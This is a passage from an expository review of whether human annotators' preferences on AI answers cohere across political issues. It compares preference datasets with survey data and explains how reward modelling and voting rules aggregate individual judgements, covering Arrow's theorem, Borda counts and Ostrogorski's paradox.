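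Every session included the same six questions, once each in the smaller study and twice each in the larger one. The researchers varied the order of the features and which patient appeared on the left, to make participants less likely to notice the repetition. They defined stability as the share of a person's answers to a repeated question that matched their more frequent choice. Someone who picked the same patient in eight sessions out of ten would score 80%, and the lowest possible score was 50%.

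Average stability was at least 99% on questions where almost everyone agreed, and between 86% and 90% on the four questions that divided participants. Boerstler and colleagues summarise the instability on controversial questions as 10–18%, although the averages for these four range from 10% to 14%. Only five of the 52 people in the larger study gave the same answer every time to all six questions.

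Participants in the kidney study answered much more consistently than Converse's respondents. On the most evenly divided question, two answers from the same person would match about 80% of the time, compared with 65% for a typical question in Converse's interviews. The 80% figure corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6 between sessions, twice Converse's figure. If answers on two issues were both this reliable, a true correlation of 0.4 between them would appear as about 0.24, so the instability would make the connection look weaker but would not hide it. The comparison favors the kidney study, however, because its sessions were days apart while Converse's interviews were years apart, and participants may have remembered their earlier answers.

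Inattention does not seem to explain why participants changed their answers. On one controversial question, they took 13.7 seconds on average when they went against their usual choice and 9.1 seconds when they followed it. The other two controversial questions in the larger study showed the same pattern.

Close calls are a better explanation for the changed answers. Boerstler and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model to estimate how much weight each participant gave to each feature, then used those weights to calculate how far apart the two patients scored for that participant. Answers to the controversial questions were more stable when the gap was larger, with a correlation of 0.43. The model predicts this pattern. If one patient scores 1.8 higher than the other, the participant should choose that patient about 86% of the time, even if their weights never change. Boerstler and colleagues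 also point out that someone who is indifferent between two patients could choose differently each time while following the same principles.

The researchers found some signs that participants' principles changed between sessions. They fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session, then compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person made the same prediction for about 80% of pairs, and models of different people did so for about 74%. When the researchers replaced the participants with a fixed rule, models fitted to different sessions matched on about 88% of pairs, so part of the disagreement comes from fitting each model to only 60 answers.

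Boerstler and colleagues read the gap between 80% and 88% as evidence that people change how they decide. But random wavering on close calls would also lower the agreement, and their fixed rule didn't include any. They were surprised that people agreed with themselves only slightly more than with others. However, each model of a single session used about a tenth of the data available for comparing different people, so the difference would probably be larger with equal amounts of data.

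All the questions in this experiment concern one issue, so the results do not show whether a participant's views on kidneys help predict their views on taxes.

### Looking for a few shared dimensions

Other researchers have tried to summarise each annotator with a few numbers. If people differ mainly along a few dimensions, such as how liberal or conservative they are or how much detail they like, some of a person's choices should be enough to place them on those dimensions and predict the rest. If political dimensions predicted people's choices on several subjects, that would be direct evidence of coherence across issues.

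Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, tried this on PRISM and Community Alignment. They started from an existing reward model, which converts a prompt x and an answer y into a list of 4,096 numbers, e(x, y). The reward for person u is

r_u(x, y) = e(x, y) · V(w + d_u)

V contains a small number of directions in this space, usually eight, that everyone shares. The weights w are also the same for everyone and describe what people generally prefer. The weights d_u describe how person u departs from this. Because the weights can be negative, one person can reward a feature that another penalises. Researchers can set every d_u to zero and see how much worse the predictions become.

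For 200 people in the Community Alignment dataset, the original reward model predicted 64% of held-out choices correctly, and the new one predicted about 67%. Removing everyone's personal weights changed the new model's accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The PRISM dataset has more people (1,029) but only about a tenth as much data on each. In PRISM, a person's fitted preferences predicted their choices no better than someone else's fitted preferences did.

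Eldagla and colleagues checked several possible reasons for the lack of improvement. They removed the penalty that keeps personal weights small, and they looked only at people with at least 200 pairs, but neither change helped. They also estimated personal weights for 60 new people, using 5 to 50 pairs from each. The resulting predictions were slightly worse than those based on the shared preference.

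They then tested whether the method could find individual differences known to exist. For 60 artificial users with strong, conflicting preferences, personal weights predicted 91% of choices, compared with 52% for a single shared preference. When they altered the PRISM data so that two groups wanted opposite things, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. The method would therefore probably have found a strong division between two groups if its representation of the answers had captured one. Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge that it could still have missed preferences that were weaker or took another form.

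Bose and colleagues' earlier method, LoRe (2025), had seemed much better at personalising predictions. Eldagla and colleagues found that its published code formatted preferred answers as ordinary text and rejected answers as lists with brackets and quotation marks. A model could therefore appear to predict people's preferences by detecting the brackets. After they corrected the formatting, accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, roughly the same as the original reward model.

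Eldagla and colleagues divided Community Alignment by turns, so a held-out choice could come from the same conversation as the choices used for fitting. Personal weights did not help even then. The method thus failed to detect stable opinions on a single subject, which people almost certainly have to some extent, as well as connections between subjects. This makes the new result weak evidence that annotators' views are unconnected across issues. The failure could come from noisy choices, too few choices on contested subjects, or a representation that does not place "conservative" answers on immigration and taxes in the same direction.

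The result is somewhat more informative about style, though mainly about what people have in common. To interpret the shared preference, Eldagla and colleagues compared its direction with those of eleven named concepts. They had a language model write pairs of answers that differed in one concept, such as fluency, and took the average difference as that concept's direction. The shared preference aligned most closely with confidence, helpfulness, fluency, diversity and formatting. Its alignment with "safety" and "values" was too weak to distinguish from chance.

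All these alignments were weak, with none above 0.08 on a scale where 1 means identical directions. They also depended on which language model wrote the examples. For repetition, examples from two models gave partly opposite directions, and diversity was no longer distinguishable from chance with the second model's examples. The labels overlapped too, with almost identical directions for "safety" and "values".

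The shared preference does not seem universal either. The shared preference fitted to PRISM predicted choices in Community Alignment less accurately than the original reward model did. The preference fitted to each dataset may therefore reflect that dataset's people, prompts and models as much as any general taste in answers. None of the eleven concepts separated liberal answers from conservative ones, so the shared preference could include a political leaning that this comparison missed.

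## Comparing preference data with survey data

Suppose people's ratings of AI answers on different issues have an average correlation of 0.05, while a survey finds 0.2. Annotators may be less coherent than the public, but the figures could also differ for reasons unrelated to coherence.

A fair comparison has four requirements. The same people should answer the survey and rate the AI answers, because coherence varies with nationality and interest in politics. The survey and the ratings should cover the same issues, because average coherence depends on which issues the researcher picks. The researcher should use the same coefficient for both and base each score on the same number of answers. The researcher should also correct both correlations for unreliability, because otherwise people would look less coherent in the noisier set of answers.

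No published study seems to meet all four requirements. A few come close enough to show what might cause a gap.

### Positions and approval from the same people

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* covers suitable people and issues for a comparison with survey data. Each of its 7,434 American participants stated a position on four of 20 issues, such as abortion, gun control and labour unions, and rated one AI answer on each of those four. The researchers collected new data because PRISM doesn't record people's positions on issues and, they say, Community Alignment has no political prompts.

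The correlations between positions on different issues were all positive, but the text gives no average to compare with the 0.2 from American election surveys. Positions on labour unions and the death penalty were only weakly related to the main liberal–conservative dimension. The researchers recruited by quota (45% conservative, 15% moderate and 40% liberal). This probably gave them a smaller share of moderates than the general public has, which would make the positions look more coherent.

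A majority of participants took the liberal side on some of their four issues and the conservative side on others. This is weak evidence of incoherence, since it rules out only very high coherence. If views on different issues were unrelated and every issue split people evenly, 87.5% of participants would have mixed positions. In a simple model where each person has their own probability of taking the liberal side, 71% would still be mixed at an average correlation of 0.2 between issues, and the share would stay above half until the correlation reached about 0.45.

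The ratings show how much of a person's position comes through in their judgement of an answer. Participants said how far they approved of the answer on a five-point scale, which the researchers converted to scores from 0 to 1. These are the averages for answers written by GPT-5.4:

| Type of answer | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Argues the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
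| Argues the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Presents both sides | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| The model's default | 0.60 | 0.72 |

The two groups' average approval differed by about one step on the five-point scale when an answer argued for one side, but hardly at all when it presented both sides, so ratings of two-sided answers were almost no guide to a participant's position. Among the five models' default answers, GPT's had the largest gap, and the smallest gap was 0.01.

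These gaps would limit how coherent the ratings could look. Suppose that approval scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, every issue splits people evenly, and people's positions on two issues correlate at 0.2. If ratings on the two issues were related only through those positions, approval of two conservative answers would correlate at about 0.04, and approval of two GPT defaults at less than 0.01. If everyone instead rated both a conservative and a liberal answer on each issue, the differences between the two ratings would correlate at about 0.07. All of these correlations are below 0.2, so the same people with the same opinions would look less coherent in their ratings than in the survey.

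People can also approve of answers they disagree with. On all 20 issues, at least one answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. The researchers had a language model label participants' written comments about the answers they liked. Among comments on default answers, 82% praised clarity or concision, and 24% praised the answer for agreeing with the participant. Survey respondents say which policy they want, but raters usually judge whether an answer is good. The rating task itself could therefore cause a low correlation between ratings.

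The dataset would support a more direct comparison than the published one. A quarter of the answers argued for one side, so there should be about 2,800 cases in which one person rated one-sided answers on two issues. A researcher could count approval of a conservative answer as a conservative judgement, reverse the scores for liberal answers, and correlate the scores across the two issues. That correlation could then be compared with the one between the same people's stated positions. People who approve of everything would not distort the result much, because the side each answer took was chosen at random.

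This comparison would meet every requirement except the correction for unreliability, because nobody rated an answer or stated a position twice. Participants rated each answer on seven related statements, such as whether it was fair and whether they approved of it. These ratings correlated well, but this only shows that people judged an answer consistently at one moment. Someone in a good mood could agree with all the favourable statements and feel differently a week later.

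### Choices between policies

Ratings of AI answers differ from ordinary survey answers in both subject and format. *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (Fuentes-Jofre and Candia, 2026) uses data in which people chose between pairs of policies. These data help separate the two differences because they share their subject with opinion surveys, but their format resembles that of preference data.

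Fuentes-Jofre and Candia's largest sample was 1,991 Chilean adults who had used an online platform to choose between proposals from a list of 90. They fitted several predictors to each person's first 18 choices and tested them on the next two.

| Information used to predict a choice | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None (random guessing) | 50.0% |
| Overall popularity of the two proposals | 67.9% |
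| The two proposals and the person's demographic details | 68.7% |
| A model of the person's own 18 earlier choices | 66.2% |

The model of people's own choices placed each person and each proposal on a two-dimensional map. It did no better than a rule that picked the more popular proposal regardless of who was choosing. The same model scored 77.3% in France and 77.8% in Brazil, but Fuentes-Jofre and Candia compared those results only with a rule that always predicts the more common label, which scores about 51% and 55%. A popularity rule might have matched the model in those countries too.

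The Chileans' choices may still have been connected, since their choices about a range of policies contained some information about ideology. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia also tried to predict whether people placed themselves on the left or the right, leaving out those at the midpoint. Using demographic details alone, they were correct 51.6% of the time, and adding each person's place on the map raised this to 67.4%. Always guessing the larger group would have been correct 57.3% of the time. The same test was less successful in France, where its accuracy of 77.4% was below the 81.0% from guessing the larger group. In Brazil it did slightly better than guessing the larger group (82.1% against 78.6%).

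The format also limits what can be learned about coherence from the Chilean choices. People chose which proposals to prioritise, and more than nine in ten choices were between proposals from different policy areas. Someone who puts a health proposal ahead of an education proposal may support both, so connections between people's priorities are not the same as connections between their positions on the issues. The model also had little data per person, since 18 choices cover at most 36 of the 90 proposals.

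The Chilean result is still useful for interpreting preference data. Eldagla and colleagues found that personal weights added almost nothing to predictions of which AI answer a person would choose. If personal weights also add little when people choose directly between policies, the cause need not be specific to AI answers or annotators. Methods that estimate a person's preferences from a modest number of choices may be too weak to detect real political differences.

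Fuentes-Jofre and Candia's main experiments suggest that it would be a mistake for researchers who have ratings but no survey answers to have a language model supply the answers from each annotator's profile. They gave language models each person's age, sex and left–right position and had them choose between the same proposals. In the main comparisons, the simulated people's places on the map varied only 0.4–10.5% as much as the real people's. Reversing the order of the two proposals changed between 12% and 31% of the models' choices.

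The simulations could even get the direction of political disagreement wrong. In Chile, the differences one model simulated between left and right over proposals had a correlation of −0.44 with the real differences. Adding a note to the prompt that 1 meant extreme left and 10 meant extreme right raised the correlation to 0.41. A gap between real ratings and simulated survey answers could therefore depend on one line of the prompt.

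### The answers on offer

A person can express a view by choosing between answers only if the answers differ on it. Zhang and colleagues argue that the answers in PRISM are too alike for a model to learn differences in values from people's choices. In their example, a user says they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If all the answers are secular, a religious annotator has to choose on other grounds, perhaps tone or length.

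To find out how common this is, Zhang and colleagues surveyed nationally representative samples in five countries, 15,000 people in total. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests and chose among four answers to each. Two expressed opposite values, one was balanced, and the fourth was a language model's default. Most of the requests concerned two dimensions that researchers had identified in the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from economic and physical security to individual self-expression.

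People's choices covered the whole range of values, but the answers of 21 language models did not. In English, almost all the models leaned towards secular and self-expression values. When a model wrote four independent answers, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time on average, and at least one stressed security 30% of the time. Newer models may answer differently.

The evidence about the people is weaker than the evidence about the models. If the requests were evenly divided between the two dimensions, each person made only about seven choices on each. People choosing at random would also have been scattered across every combination of values. The spread therefore doesn't establish that people had lasting differences in values, though it would be surprising if they had none. The finding that the models' answers were alike doesn't depend on whether people had such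 differences.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether four standard methods could steer a model towards either end of each dimension. All four worked poorly with PRISM's original answers, even though these came from 21 models. They worked much better with sets of answers that one model had written together, as in Community Alignment. These sets included a traditional answer 60% of the time and one stressing security 53% of the time. The poor results with the original data were therefore due at least partly to the answers.

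A narrow choice of answers could hide much of the correlation between people's positions on different issues. Suppose that positions on two issues have a correlation of 0.2, and that a choice reflects someone's position only when the set of answers contains a real alternative. Otherwise, the choice depends on something unrelated. The correlation between choices is then 0.2 multiplied by the square of the share of sets with a real alternative. If that share is 15%, the correlation between choices is 0.0045, which would be almost impossible to detect. If the share is 60%, the correlation is about 0.07.

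Correcting for unreliability would not solve this problem. An annotator who picks the shortest answer whenever the answers express the same values will make the same choice each time she sees them, so her choices are perfectly reliable and the correction leaves the correlation unchanged. A study could therefore meet all four requirements for a fair comparison and still underestimate people's coherence, because the answers they choose between don't differ in the values they express.

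Sharply opposed answers may remind annotators which side they usually support, and so make their choices more coherent than they would be in an ordinary conversation. The survey questions should present the alternatives just as starkly, so that the reminder is equally strong in the preference data and the survey data.

### What people ask for and what they rate highly

Preference data can also be compared with what people say they want from a model. Before rating any answers, PRISM participants wrote a few sentences on how an AI system should behave. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) sorted 1,500 of these statements by the values they mentioned. Truthfulness appeared in 49% of them, and no other value appeared in more than a quarter.

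Even people who asked for truthfulness wanted different things. Some wanted claims with sources, some wanted expert opinion, and some wanted the model to give unpopular views. People openly disagreed about other features, such as how human a model should seem and how strict its limits on content should be. Many also distinguished between what a model should do by default and what it should do on request, a distinction that a choice between two answers doesn't record.

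When rating answers, people seem to reward somewhat different qualities. Eldagla and colleagues fitted a shared preference to annotators' choices, and it aligned most closely with confidence, helpfulness and fluency, though only weakly. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, participants praised factual accuracy in their comments on 24% of the default answers they liked, far less often than they praised clarity.

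The contrast is suggestive, but the figures come from different people answering different questions, so they do not show that people ignore their own stated values. The PRISM statements averaged 40 words, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale describe them as "top of mind", so someone who left out truthfulness may still care about it. An annotator who wants the truth but cannot check a claim might also reasonably treat a confident, well-written answer as more likely to be true.

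Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale suggest that models' continuing factual errors are a sign that current methods fail to identify what people want. But the errors could also persist because annotators miss them, or because developers do not know how to prevent them.

The different meanings of truthfulness can make consistent people look inconsistent. Suppose 100 people ask for a truthful model. Half mean one that gives the expert consensus, and half mean one that gives views experts dismiss. All 100 then choose between a mainstream answer about diet and a dissenting one. Each person picks the kind of answer they asked for, so the choices split evenly. A researcher who had grouped all 100 under "truthfulness" would conclude that wanting a truthful model did not predict their choices.

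Coders can also disagree about which category a statement belongs in. Two people independently coded a tenth of the PRISM statements, with an average kappa of 0.49. Kappa measures agreement, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect. For a value that each coder finds in half the statements, a kappa of 0.49 means they agree on about 75% of the statements. Errors of this size would make any real connection between what people request and what they rate highly look weaker than it is.

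PRISM links each person's statements to their ratings, which allows a better test. A researcher could check whether people who asked for sources rated answers with sources higher than other people did. This would avoid the ambiguous word "truthfulness" and compare each request with an easily identified feature of an answer.

### Finding the cause of a gap

If annotators' ratings look less coherent than public opinion, the reason could be who the annotators are, the task they were given, the answers they could choose from or how the researcher coded the responses. Different evidence would support each explanation.

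| Possible cause | How it would arise | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| People | The annotators' views are less connected than the public's | Their own survey answers are also less coherent, after correction for unreliability |
| Task | They reward good answers that they disagree with | The correlation rises when they choose the answer closest to their own view |
| Answers on offer | The answers take the same position, or none | The correlation rises when the answers take opposite sides but are otherwise similar |
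| Coding | The researcher misjudges which side an answer takes | The correlation rises when independent coders correct the labels |

One experiment could test all four by extending the design suggested earlier, in which annotators answer survey questions and judge AI answers on the same issues, with some questions and judgments repeated. After the survey, the researchers would randomly assign each annotator to one of four groups. Two groups would compare ordinary model answers, and two would compare answers that take opposite sides. In each pair of groups, one group would choose the better answer, and the other would choose the answer closest to their own view. Independent coders would label every answer.

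With 1,000 people in each group, the measured correlation between two issues would typically be off by about 0.03 by chance. Groups of this size are large enough to distinguish a correlation of 0.2 from one of 0.07, and averaging over many pairs of issues would make the comparison more precise.

The survey should take place at least a week before the rating task. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, participants stated their position on an issue just before rating an answer about it, which may have led some to rate in line with that position. If using opposed answers and asking about people's own views made the ratings as coherent across issues as the survey answers, the annotators would have been coherent all along. If the survey answers were as weakly connected across issues as the ratings, better answers and clearer questions would not be enough to produce coherent preference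 data.

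## What aggregation requires of individual preferences

If such an experiment found that annotators' judgements on different issues are unconnected, developers could still combine those judgements through a vote or a reward model. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, includes several results about what can go wrong when a group combines its members' judgements. The main ones assume that each person is consistent in some way, but not that her view on immigration helps to predict her view on taxes.

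### What the theorems assume

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow studied rules that turn individual rankings into a collective ranking. He assumed that each person's ranking is complete, so she can compare any two options, and transitive, so her preferences never run in a circle. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, summarise the conditions he placed on the rule:

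- It must work for every combination of individual rankings.
- The collective ranking must also be complete and transitive.
- If everyone prefers A to B, the group must prefer A to B.
- The group's preference between A and B must depend only on how people rank those two options. This condition is known as independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Arrow proved that with three or more options, only a dictatorship meets all four conditions. In a dictatorship, the group always adopts one particular person's preferences.

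According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem*, the rule must handle "any coherent individual preferences", where "coherent" means only complete and transitive. The 1,000 people who got their views on immigration and taxes from separate coin tosses would qualify, as long as each could rank the options without contradicting herself.

Majority voting can fail to produce a ranking, because individually consistent preferences can combine into a cycle. Suppose three annotators rank a strict, a balanced and a permissive answer about immigration. One ranks them strict, balanced, permissive; another balanced, permissive, strict; and the third permissive, strict, balanced. Two of the three then prefer strict to balanced, two prefer balanced to permissive, and two prefer permissive to strict. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that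 no rewards can reproduce such a cycle, because the strict answer's reward would have to be higher than itself. A reward model fitted to these three rankings would give all three answers the same reward.

Other rules always produce a ranking, but they can disagree about what it should be. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters:

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
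| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place, so C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. The majorities form a cycle, so ranked pairs drops the narrowest one (A over B) and elects B. The winner depends entirely on the rule, even though every voter has a consistent ranking.

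John Harsanyi, another economist, proved a more encouraging theorem in 1955. He assumed that people have expected-utility preferences, meaning each person chooses between gambles as if she gave every outcome a number and picked the gamble with the highest average. He assumed the same of the group, and also that the group is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are. The group's number for each outcome must then be a weighted sum of its members' numbers. A person's numbers can reflect any mixture of views on immigration and taxes. But the sum depends on how strongly people prefer one outcome to another, which a choice between two answers does not record.

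### The voting rule inside a reward model

Fitting a reward model is also a way of combining rankings. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that under idealised conditions the fitted model ranks answers in the same order as a Borda count. An answer's Borda score here is the chance that a random annotator prefers it to another random answer.

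Halpern and colleagues prove that the rewards that minimize the Bradley–Terry penalty rank answers by their actual win rates. At the minimum, the average win rate that the rewards predict for each answer must equal its actual win rate. If the prediction were too low, for example, raising the answer's reward would reduce the penalty. The ranking follows because a higher reward always means a higher predicted win rate.

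This differs from majority voting. Suppose 60 annotators rank the answers about immigration in the order strict, balanced, permissive, and 40 rank them in the order balanced, permissive, strict.

| Answer | Preferred to strict | Preferred to balanced | Preferred to permissive | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Balanced | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Permissive | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

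The balanced answer gets the highest reward, although the strict one would beat either of the others in a majority vote. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count favours widely acceptable answers over those with a narrower majority behind them. Critics object that this can favour bland answers over distinctive ones.

Without the permissive answer, the strict answer would beat the balanced answer 60% to 40%. The order of these two answers therefore depends on a third that nobody ranks first, which violates Arrow's independence condition.

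Near-duplicate answers can also change the ranking. Suppose the dataset contained four versions of the balanced answer, and annotators were indifferent between them. Each version would win half its comparisons with the other three, so its Borda score would fall to 58%, and the strict answer would lead again with 60%. Halpern and colleagues consider this a particular problem for language models, which often write the same answer in slightly different words. They describe a method that gives less weight to answers that are similar to many others, but a developer still has to decide how to measure similarity.

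Siththaranjan and colleagues add that annotators can gain by misreporting their preferences. In the example, the 60 who like the strict answer best could pretend to prefer the permissive answer to the balanced one. This would cut the balanced answer's score from 70% to 40% and put the strict answer first.

The Borda result applies to a single prompt. It assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen answers, and a reward model that can give each answer any score, independently of the others. Real training departs from these conditions in several ways:

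- If developers first replace conflicting labels with the majority's choice, Halpern and colleagues note, the reward model ranks answers by how many majority contests they win (the Copeland rule), which would put the strict answer first.
- Often only one annotator judges each pair. Xiao and colleagues show that the reward model then puts an answer first if it wins all its comparisons. This partly explains, in their view, why the method works well in practice. But the answer that wins in the dataset may not be the one most people prefer. If a different random annotator judged each pair in the example, the strict answer would win both its comparisons 36% of the time and the balanced answer 40% of the time. The rest of the time there would be a cycle.
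- A real reward model uses the same parameters to score every answer, so changing one reward also changes others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that such a model can rank A below B even if every annotator prefers A. The proof shows that this is possible, not that it is common.

A Borda count also differs from the sum of utilities in Harsanyi's theorem. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises college applicants. Most users come from well-off families and would rather not read about a grant for poorer students, but the few who need the grant benefit greatly. If 80 users each lose 1 unit of utility from seeing the information and 20 each gain 20 units, including it raises total utility by 320 units. The comparisons record only that 80 of the 100 users preferred the answer without it, so a Borda count over the two answers favors leaving it out.

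Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank answers by average utility from comparisons pooled from different people, however many comparisons there are. Reward modelling does recover the ranking when the differences between people act like random noise that is equally large for every answer. That condition seems unlikely to hold on contested issues, because people usually differ more about one-sided answers than about balanced ones.

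### One dimension and several

None of these problems depends on how people's views on different issues are related. But Arrow required rules to work for every combination of rankings, and correlation across issues can make the combinations that cause these problems less common.

The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting works well when the options lie on a line and preferences are single-peaked. A person's preferences are single-peaked if she has a favourite point on the line and likes options less the further they are from it on either side. With an odd number of people, the favourite option of the person in the middle then beats every other option. For example, she and everyone to her right prefer her favourite to any option on its left, and they form a majority.

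No ordering of the three answers makes all the rankings in the immigration cycle single-peaked, as Morreau (2014) points out in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*. Whichever answer goes in the middle, one annotator ranks it last.

With two issues, such as taxes and immigration, each person's position is a point on a plane. Suppose each person prefers the package of policies closest to her own position. If everyone's position on taxes follows exactly from her position on immigration, all the points lie on one line, and the middle person's package beats every other package. Otherwise, there is usually no such winner.

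For example, suppose three people have positions on immigration and taxes, each measured from 0 to 10. Ana's is (0, 0), Ben's is (10, 0) and Carla's is (5, 10). These are their distances from three packages:

| Package | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 3) | 5.8 | 5.8 | 7.0 |
| (5, 1) | 5.1 | 5.1 | 9.0 |
| (7, 3) | 7.6 | 4.2 | 7.3 |

Ana and Ben would vote to replace (5, 3) with (5, 1). Ben and Carla would then replace (5, 1) with (7, 3), and Ana and Carla would replace (7, 3) with (5, 3), which brings the group back to where it started.

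The economist Charles Plott showed in 1967 that a stable winner generally requires people's positions to pair off exactly in opposite directions around it. The political scientist Richard McKelvey showed in 1976 that when there is no stable winner, a series of majority votes can lead from any package to any other, at least when people prefer packages closer to their own ideal. Whoever sets the order of the votes could then largely decide the outcome.

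The correlation between the two issues is zero in this example, but low correlation does not always prevent a stable winner. If four people's positions are at the corners of a square and a fifth person's is in the centre, the correlation is also zero, yet no more than two of the five would ever vote to move away from the centre. High correlation does not guarantee a stable winner either. If three people's positions are almost on a line, the middle person's package can still lose even when the correlation is 0.99, but only to packages very close to it, so the instability matters much less.

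### Separate prompts and whole packages

A language model answers questions on many issues, so its users get a package of answers. Reward modelling combines preferences separately for each prompt and never compares packages. The model is then trained to raise the average reward over all the prompts.

Comparing answers one issue at a time can give a sound judgement of packages of answers only if people's preferences are separable, meaning that their preference on one issue does not depend on how the others are settled. Suppose an annotator wants a model that does not favour one political side overall. She would accept a conservative answer on immigration if the answer on taxes were liberal, and a liberal one if the answer on taxes were conservative. When she compares two answers on immigration, she cannot state this condition. A prompt can include the conversation so far, so a reward model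 could learn to balance answers within a conversation, but not across separate ones.

*The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (Grandi, 2014) gives an example in which three voters decide on three proposals by majority. Each voter supports a different two, so every proposal passes by two votes to one, although nobody voted for all three. Suppose the proposals are a hospital, a school and a railway, and all three voters think that paying for everything would bankrupt the town. The vote then selects the package that every voter likes least, even less than building nothing.

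In the datasets described earlier, people judge one answer or request at a time, so their judgements do not show how common non-separable preferences are. Such preferences can be coherent. The annotator who wants overall balance applies one principle to both immigration and taxes, and because this links the two issues, it is unsound to combine her judgements prompt by prompt. The people who got their views from coin tosses would not raise this problem if they cared about each issue separately.

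When preferences are separable, deciding each issue by majority is much easier to defend. *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2025) shows that if everyone gives the issues the same weights, only the package with the majority position on every issue can be unbeaten. If a package goes against the majority on some issue, switching that issue alone produces a package that a majority prefers. But even the package with every majority position can lose to another one.

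### A majority on every issue

The best-known example takes its name from Moisei Ostrogorski, who criticised party government in 1902. Five people have views on three issues and care equally about each:

| Person | Immigration | Taxes | Guns | Preferred side overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Liberal | Conservative | Conservative | Conservative |
| 2 | Conservative | Liberal | Conservative | Conservative |
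| 3 | Conservative | Conservative | Liberal | Conservative |
| 4 | Liberal | Liberal | Liberal | Liberal |
| 5 | Liberal | Liberal | Liberal | Liberal |
| Majority | Liberal | Liberal | Liberal | Conservative |

The liberal side wins every issue by three votes to two, but three of the five people prefer the all-conservative package to the all-liberal one. Grandi calls this a strict version of Ostrogorski's paradox. Baharav and colleagues call it Anscombe's paradox, and use "Ostrogorski's paradox" for any case in which the package of majority positions loses to some other package.

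A compromise package that is liberal on immigration and taxes but conservative on guns agrees with four of the five people on two of the three issues. It beats the all-conservative package by two votes to one, with two people indifferent. But it loses to the all-liberal package by three votes to two, because the two packages differ only on guns and three of the five people are liberal on that issue. The all-liberal package loses to the all-conservative one, so the three packages form a cycle.

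The correlation between any two issues in the table is 0.17, close to the average of 0.2 in American election surveys. The paradox can therefore arise without people being unusually incoherent, but only if a small majority are each on the losing side of most issues while the rest are on the winning side of nearly all of them.

Either of two simple conditions rules out the strict version. The first is that the majority averages at least three-quarters across the issues. For most people to disagree with the package on most issues, more than a quarter of all answers would have to be disagreements (more than half the issues for more than half the people), and a three-quarters average leaves at most a quarter. The second condition, described in *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* (2023), is that no two people differ on more than about 41% of the issues. Neither condition is likely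 to hold on divisive subjects, where majorities are smaller and some people disagree with each other about nearly everything.

Baharav and colleagues also prove that checking whether any package beats the majority's is computationally hard in general. With ten yes-or-no issues, a computer could try all 1,024 packages, but each extra issue doubles that number.

### Ten issues

A larger example shows more directly what correlation changes. Suppose a large population is split 60 to 40 on each of ten issues, and training leads a model to take the majority's side on all of them. The table shows how many people agree with the model if their views are independent, perfectly correlated, or correlated at 0.2 between each pair of issues. (The 0.2 column assumes that each person has her own probability of taking the majority's side, and that these probabilities follow a beta distribution.)

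| Agrees with the model on | Independent views | Correlation of 0.2 | Perfectly correlated views |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten issues | 0.6% | 8% | 60% |
| More than half | 63% | 59% | 60% |
| At least five | 83% | 71% | 60% |
| None | 0.01% | 2% | 40% |

The average person agrees with the model on six issues in every column, because each issue has the same 60% majority. Correlation changes only how that agreement is distributed among people. When views are independent, only 6 people in 1,000 agree with the whole package, but very few disagree with nearly all of it. When views are perfectly correlated, 60 people in 100 agree with the package on every issue and the other 40 disagree with all of it.

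Low coherence therefore means that almost nobody agrees with the majority's package on every issue, but it spreads the disappointment more evenly. If views were independent, no other package would match more people. The chance that someone agrees with a package on all ten issues is the product of the ten separate chances, and taking the minority's side on any issue cuts one of them from 60% to 40%. Full matches are rare because there are so many possible combinations of views.

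The number of issues a person loses on is only a rough measure of her disappointment. Someone who loses on abortion alone may mind more than someone who loses on four issues she barely cares about.

Ostrogorski's paradox does not occur in any of the three columns, because most people agree with the model on more than half the issues. But the five-person example had almost the same correlation as the middle column. The average correlation between pairs of issues is therefore not enough to determine whether a majority of people would reject the majority's package.

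### Consistent people and inconsistent majorities

The ten issues in this example have no logical connection, so any combination of answers is possible. When issues are logically connected, majority voting can produce a contradiction even though every individual is consistent, a problem known as the discursive dilemma. Grandi traces it to studies of how courts reach decisions and credits Christian List and Philip Pettit with first treating it mathematically, in 2002.

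Suppose three annotators hold these views:

| | Immigration lowers wages | If immigration lowers wages, the government should reduce it | The government should reduce immigration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Annotator 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Annotator 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers are inconsistent even though each annotator's are consistent. A model that learned to give the majority's answer to each question, posed as a separate prompt, would accept both premises and reject the conclusion that follows from them.

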